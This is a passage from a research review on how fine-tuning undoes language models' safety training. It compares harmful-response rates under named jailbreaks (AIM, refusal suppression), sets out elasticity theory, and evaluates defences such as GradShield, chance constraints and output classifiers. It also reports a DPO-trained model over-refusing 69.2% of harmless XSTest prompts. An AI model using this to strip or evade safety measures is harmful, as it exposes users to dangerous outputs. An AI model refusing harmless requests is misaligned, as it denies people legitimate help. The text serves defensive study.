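*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) documented the effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo after one epoch of fine-tuning on widely used instruction data. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and the harmful rate is the share that scored 5. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

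| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | +4.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | +3.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | +2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | +1.9 |

The 0.3% rate comes from a single request out of 330, so the figure of 4.2 nats is rough. The models answered at temperature 0, so the rates don't capture requests for which a harmful answer became more likely but not likely enough to be produced.

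Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally raised the harmful rate further, while extra epochs did not reliably do so. Safety declined more on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other requests. They suggest that fine-tuning may cause forgetting of the safety training, or that the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. Meta had trained Llama 2 with SFT and RLHF, so these results don't show how well the effects of DPO last.

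### DPO before and after harmless fine-tuning

Guan and colleagues tested DPO directly by fine-tuning their three DPO-trained models, and the same models without DPO, on 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The next table shows the rates of harmful responses under the two jailbreaks. DPO's advantage is the log-odds of a harmful response without DPO minus the log-odds with it, calculated from those rates.

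| Model | Jailbreak | Without DPO | With DPO | DPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AIM | 83.3% → 84.9% | 1.3% → 41.0% | 5.9 → 2.1 nats |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIM | 16.6% → 39.3% | 0% → 2.9% | at least 3.0 → 3.1 nats |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AIM | 23.3% → 96.2% | 6.7% → 86.9% | 1.4 → 1.3 nats |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | refusal suppression | 34.9% → 51.9% | 0.3% → 17.0% | 5.2 → 1.7 nats |
| Llama-3.1-8B | refusal suppression | 29.7% → 35.8% | 0% → 14.7% | at least 3.8 → 1.2 nats |
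| Qwen2.5-14B | refusal suppression | 21.7% → 30.4% | 4.8% → 13.1% | 1.7 → 1.1 nats |

In all six rows, the DPO-trained model remained safer than its counterpart, by 1.1 to 3.1 nats. Fine-tuning therefore removed much, but not all, of DPO's effect in the small Qwen model. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the jump to 86.9% under AIM is weak evidence about DPO's effect, because the model without DPO jumped to 96.2%. Fine-tuning there mainly undid the earlier safety training by Qwen's developers.

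On direct requests, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 0.4% to 3.6% in the DPO-trained models and from 2.8% to 7.6% without DPO. Almost all of the increase with DPO came from the smallest model, which went from no harmful answers to about 25 in 313. Llama went from three harmful answers to six, which could easily be chance.

Fine-tuning also undid some unwanted effects of DPO. The small Qwen model refused 69.2% of harmless XSTest prompts after DPO but only 32.4% after fine-tuning. The average score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 71% to 80%. A developer who checked only these two results would conclude that fine-tuning had improved the model.

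The fine-tuning run used about 313 updates, compared with 42 to 84 for DPO. Lighter fine-tuning might have left more of DPO's effect in place. The main results also come from one training seed, so the differences between models are less certain than the general rise.

### New data and repeated tests

Fraser and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning makes models more harmful because of the content of the data or because of the process itself, for example storing the weights at lower precision. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, but replaced the original answers with the model's own. The resulting models were far less harmful than those trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after one epoch than before fine-tuning, but slightly less safe by the end.

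Some of this follows from the mathematics. If a model learns from its own samples, drawn at temperature 1, the average push on its weights is initially zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The experiment shows that the fine-tuning procedure does little harm when the data contain nothing new for the model to learn. It can't show which feature of the original answers caused the damage, because they differed from the model's own answers in both content and format.

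Fine-tuning also makes it harder to measure how often a model responds harmfully. When Fraser and colleagues ran the same safety test five times on the same model, the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One likely reason is that fine-tuned models refuse only some of the time on many requests that the originals almost always refuse. If the total probability of a harmful response to a request is 2%, two sampled responses will differ in whether they are harmful about 4% of the time, but at 50% they will differ half the time. Testing only once before and once after fine-tuning can therefore give a wrong estimate of the rebound, even if the model and data are fixed.

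Fine-tuning can also make the answers more toxic. After fine-tuning, the Mistral model fulfilled more hate-speech requests, and the average and maximum toxicity of its answers rose. The Llama model also fulfilled more requests, but its answers were about as toxic as before.

### Tracking the first word of a refusal

In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the first token of answers to harmful requests during fine-tuning. At the start, "I", which usually began a refusal such as "I cannot", was the most likely first token for every request in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and for about 85% of requests in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In all three models, the share of requests for which "I" was most likely then fell to zero, while the share for "Sure" approached 100%. This change took 10 to 15 updates in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and 20 to 25 in Llama 2.

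The fine-tuning data in this experiment included harmful answers, so the result shows how quickly a response's opening can change, but not how harmless data would affect it. The share also depends only on which token ranks first for each request. It can drop from 100% to zero if two tokens with similar probabilities swap ranks on every request, even if neither probability changes much.

In *GradShield*, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless data alone, and its average harmfulness stayed near 1 on a five-point scale. In the 2023 experiment with Alpaca, Llama 2's average rose from 1.05 to 1.79 on a similar scale. The type of data may explain the difference. *GradShield* mainly used dialogue summarization, a narrow task whose answers have little in common with replies to harmful requests, while fine-tuning on Alpaca trains a model to comply with all kinds of instructions.

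### Harm rates and the original texts

The harm rates and first-token counts don't measure whether the rejected responses regained their lost likelihood. Suppose DPO lowers the log-likelihood of a rejected 200-token answer by 26 nats, 4 on the first token and 22 on the rest, and later fine-tuning restores only the first token's probability. That exact answer is still about 3.6 billion times less likely than before DPO, but the model may begin harmful answers as often as it did then and complete them in other words.

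DPO lowers the likelihood of nearly all fluent text outside the preference pairs, and ordinary SFT might reverse that general drop. A rejected response could then regain, for example, 20 nats while the model kept refusing, because harmless text would have regained just as much.

A direct test would measure the log-likelihood of the same rejected texts under the reference model, the DPO-trained model and the fine-tuned model, along with harmless controls of similar length. Two measurements in the existing studies are close to this. The first-token score in *GradShield* is a log-likelihood, but it covers only one position. Some defences track the log-likelihood of safe responses, but that can fall without any particular harmful text becoming more likely.

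### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) proposes a more general explanation, a theory of elasticity in which a language model behaves somewhat like a spring. "Resistance" is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. "Rebound", used more narrowly here than elsewhere, means that the more deeply developers have aligned a model, the faster it returns to its pretrained distribution under reverse fine-tuning, which teaches the opposite of the alignment data.

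The theory treats training as data compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the compression rate of model p on a dataset D as

$$\gamma_p^{D} = \frac{H(D)}{H_p(D)},$$

where H(D) is the entropy of the data and H_p(D) is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-likelihood under the model. If the entropy is 50 nats per response and the model needs 100, the rate is 0.5. It reaches 1 when the model's predictions match the data perfectly. The theory therefore concerns log-likelihoods, averaged over whole datasets, and not the rate of harmful answers.

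The pull back towards pretraining comes from the difference in dataset size. Even if each of Llama 2's SFT examples had 1,000 tokens, its pretraining data would be over 70,000 times larger than its SFT data. On this account, a larger pretraining corpus should strengthen the pull.

Ji and colleagues report resistance and rebound in several language models. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, models trained on more positive examples performed better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on negative ones. Larger models rebounded more strongly, with a steeper initial decline followed by a slower one.

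The comparison to a spring is imperfect because a stretched spring pulls back by itself, while a model's weights change only when someone trains it again. That later training normally leaves out the pretraining data, so any return to pretrained behaviour has to come from the new examples. In reverse fine-tuning, those examples teach the reversal directly, so the experiments are weaker evidence about whether harmless data would have the same effect.

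Faster deterioration could also have a simpler cause: larger first updates on the negative examples. In SFT, the upward push on the correct token's logit is one minus the token's probability, so a token at 50% gets a push of 0.5 and one at 1% gets 0.99. A model with more positive training assigns lower probability to the negative examples and therefore gets a larger push. In this example, that can account for a twofold difference, but not a much greater one.

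The amount of training data poorly predicts how much a model resists change. A few thousand DPO pairs removed nearly all of the small Qwen model's harmful answers under AIM, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the pull back toward pretrained behavior depends mainly on the size of the pretraining corpus. The theory could still hold if the change was shallow, since harmless fine-tuning then reversed about two thirds of it.

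Model size also has a less regular effect in Guan and colleagues' results. Under AIM, fine-tuning raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by 4.0 nats in the DPO-trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 4.5 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Under refusal suppression, the rises were 4.2 and 1.1. These models were fine-tuned on harmless data and had a different history of safety training, so the results don't refute the finding about reverse fine-tuning, but they make it risky to assume that larger models always rebound more.

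### Does a larger initial fall last longer?

Elasticity predicts that fine-tuning shifts the log-odds of harmful responses more in more deeply aligned models, which would cancel some or all of the extra protection from a larger initial fall. If the shift were the same for every model, a larger initial fall would always leave a safer model.

The DPO results fall between these two cases. The small Qwen model gained 5.9 and 5.2 nats from DPO under the two jailbreaks and kept 2.1 and 1.7 after fine-tuning. The large one gained only 1.4 and 1.7 but kept 1.3 and 1.1. The small model therefore lost much more of its gain but still kept more than the large one. The two models differ in size and started from very different harmful rates, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer trained one model for longer.

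A comparison within one model gave the opposite result, though for a different method. Guan and colleagues also made Llama-3.1-8B safer by steering, which changes the model's internal activations as it generates text. Before harmless fine-tuning, the harmful rate under AIM was 7.7% with steering at the 8th layer and 15.3% with steering at the 16th. After fine-tuning, the rates were 71.2% and 9.9%, respectively.

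Researchers therefore can't infer from the initial drop in likelihood alone whether it will last. To isolate the effect for DPO, they could save one model at several points during preference training, fine-tune each version in the same way, and compare the rise in log-odds and the final level.

### Defences during and after fine-tuning

The simplest defence is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues did this while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, 250 safety examples lowered the final harmful rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, 500 lowered it to 19.7%, and 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. All of these rates are well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

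*GradShield* removes the examples it estimates would most reduce a model's safety before training. It measures safety as the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" on a harmful request, and uses gradients to estimate how far each training example would lower that score. Hu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples.

| Defence | Non-refusals after fine-tuning |
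|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Added safety examples | 93% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 7% |
| GradShield | 1% |

The model's non-refusal rate before fine-tuning was 4%, and the filter didn't reduce the quality of its summaries. The rates are based on 100 requests, and any answer without a phrase from a list of refusals counts as a non-refusal, even if it is evasive. One round of filtering was much less effective when harmful examples made up half the data, leaving the rate at 26%, but a second round lowered it to 1%. When harmful examples made up 90% of the data, the rate was still 25% after two rounds. The scores must also be computed with a model that is still safe, because a compromised model no longer separates harmful examples from harmless ones.

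A third approach limits how far fine-tuning can lower the likelihood of safe responses. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, argue that an average can hide large losses on a few prompts. They measure the loss in log-likelihood for each safe response y_i,

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i),$$

and require that at most 5% of the responses lose more than 0.1 nats, which is about a tenth of their probability. Whenever an ordinary update would break the limit, the method makes the smallest correction that keeps it. This is called a chance constraint.

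A count of violations has no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp. With their settings, the ramp is max(0, 1 + 10(Δ_i − 0.1)), which simplifies to 10 max(0, Δ_i). The average loss must then stay at or below 0.005 nats, with any gain counted as zero. This guarantees the 5% limit, because the average would exceed 0.005 if more than 5% of responses lost over 0.1 nats. But the penalty grows only in proportion to each loss, so in practice the constraint differs from one on an ordinary average mainly because gains on some responses can't offset losses on others.

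Tests of the method used training data with 5% to 50% harmful examples. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-4B when half the examples were harmful and the rest were film reviews to classify. A classifier gave each answer a harm score between 0 and 1. The harmful rate is the share of answers that scored above 0.4, and the 90th percentile is the score that a tenth of the answers exceeded.

| Defence | How it works | Harmful rate | 90th percentile of harm score | Task accuracy |
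|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.6% | 0.890 | 97.3% |
| Vaccine | Prepares the model for later shifts during safety training | 68.8% | 0.962 | 96.3% |
| Booster | Simulates harmful updates during safety training | 66.5% | 0.940 | 94.3% |
| SafeGrad | Removes conflicts between task and safety gradients | 44.5% | 0.843 | 96.7% |
| AsFT | Penalizes movement away from the safety direction | 37.1% | 0.774 | 95.2% |
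| SafeLoRA | Corrects the finished update | 36.3% | 0.721 | 95.2% |
| Chance constraint | Limits losses on safe responses | 34.0% | 0.726 | 95.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the model had a harmful rate of 35.0% and a 90th percentile of 0.738, so the constraint kept its safety almost unchanged. The constraint's lead over SafeLoRA and AsFT is no larger than the variation between training runs. It reduced accuracy much more on grade-school maths, to 26.7% from 63.3% without a defence, though AsFT and SafeLoRA reached only about 14%.

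This kind of constraint preserves whatever safety the model has when fine-tuning starts, which here was sometimes poor. The preceding safety stage, SFT on 5,000 responses labelled safe, raised the harmful rate from 43.4% to 54.6% in Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. The constrained Llama model ended at 77.6%, lower than the 91.0% it reached without a defence but higher than the 55.3% before the safety stage.

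Developers can also leave the fine-tuned model alone and check its answers. Guan and colleagues passed the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers through a larger model and used a small classifier on the larger model's internal state to flag harmful ones. Replacing flagged answers with a refusal lowered the average harmful rate over the two jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2%, slightly below the 5.8% before fine-tuning. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. The jailbreaks were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would work against users who adapt to it. Blocking also leaves the fine-tuned model's probabilities unchanged, so anyone who can run the weights without the classifier still gets the 50% harmful rate.
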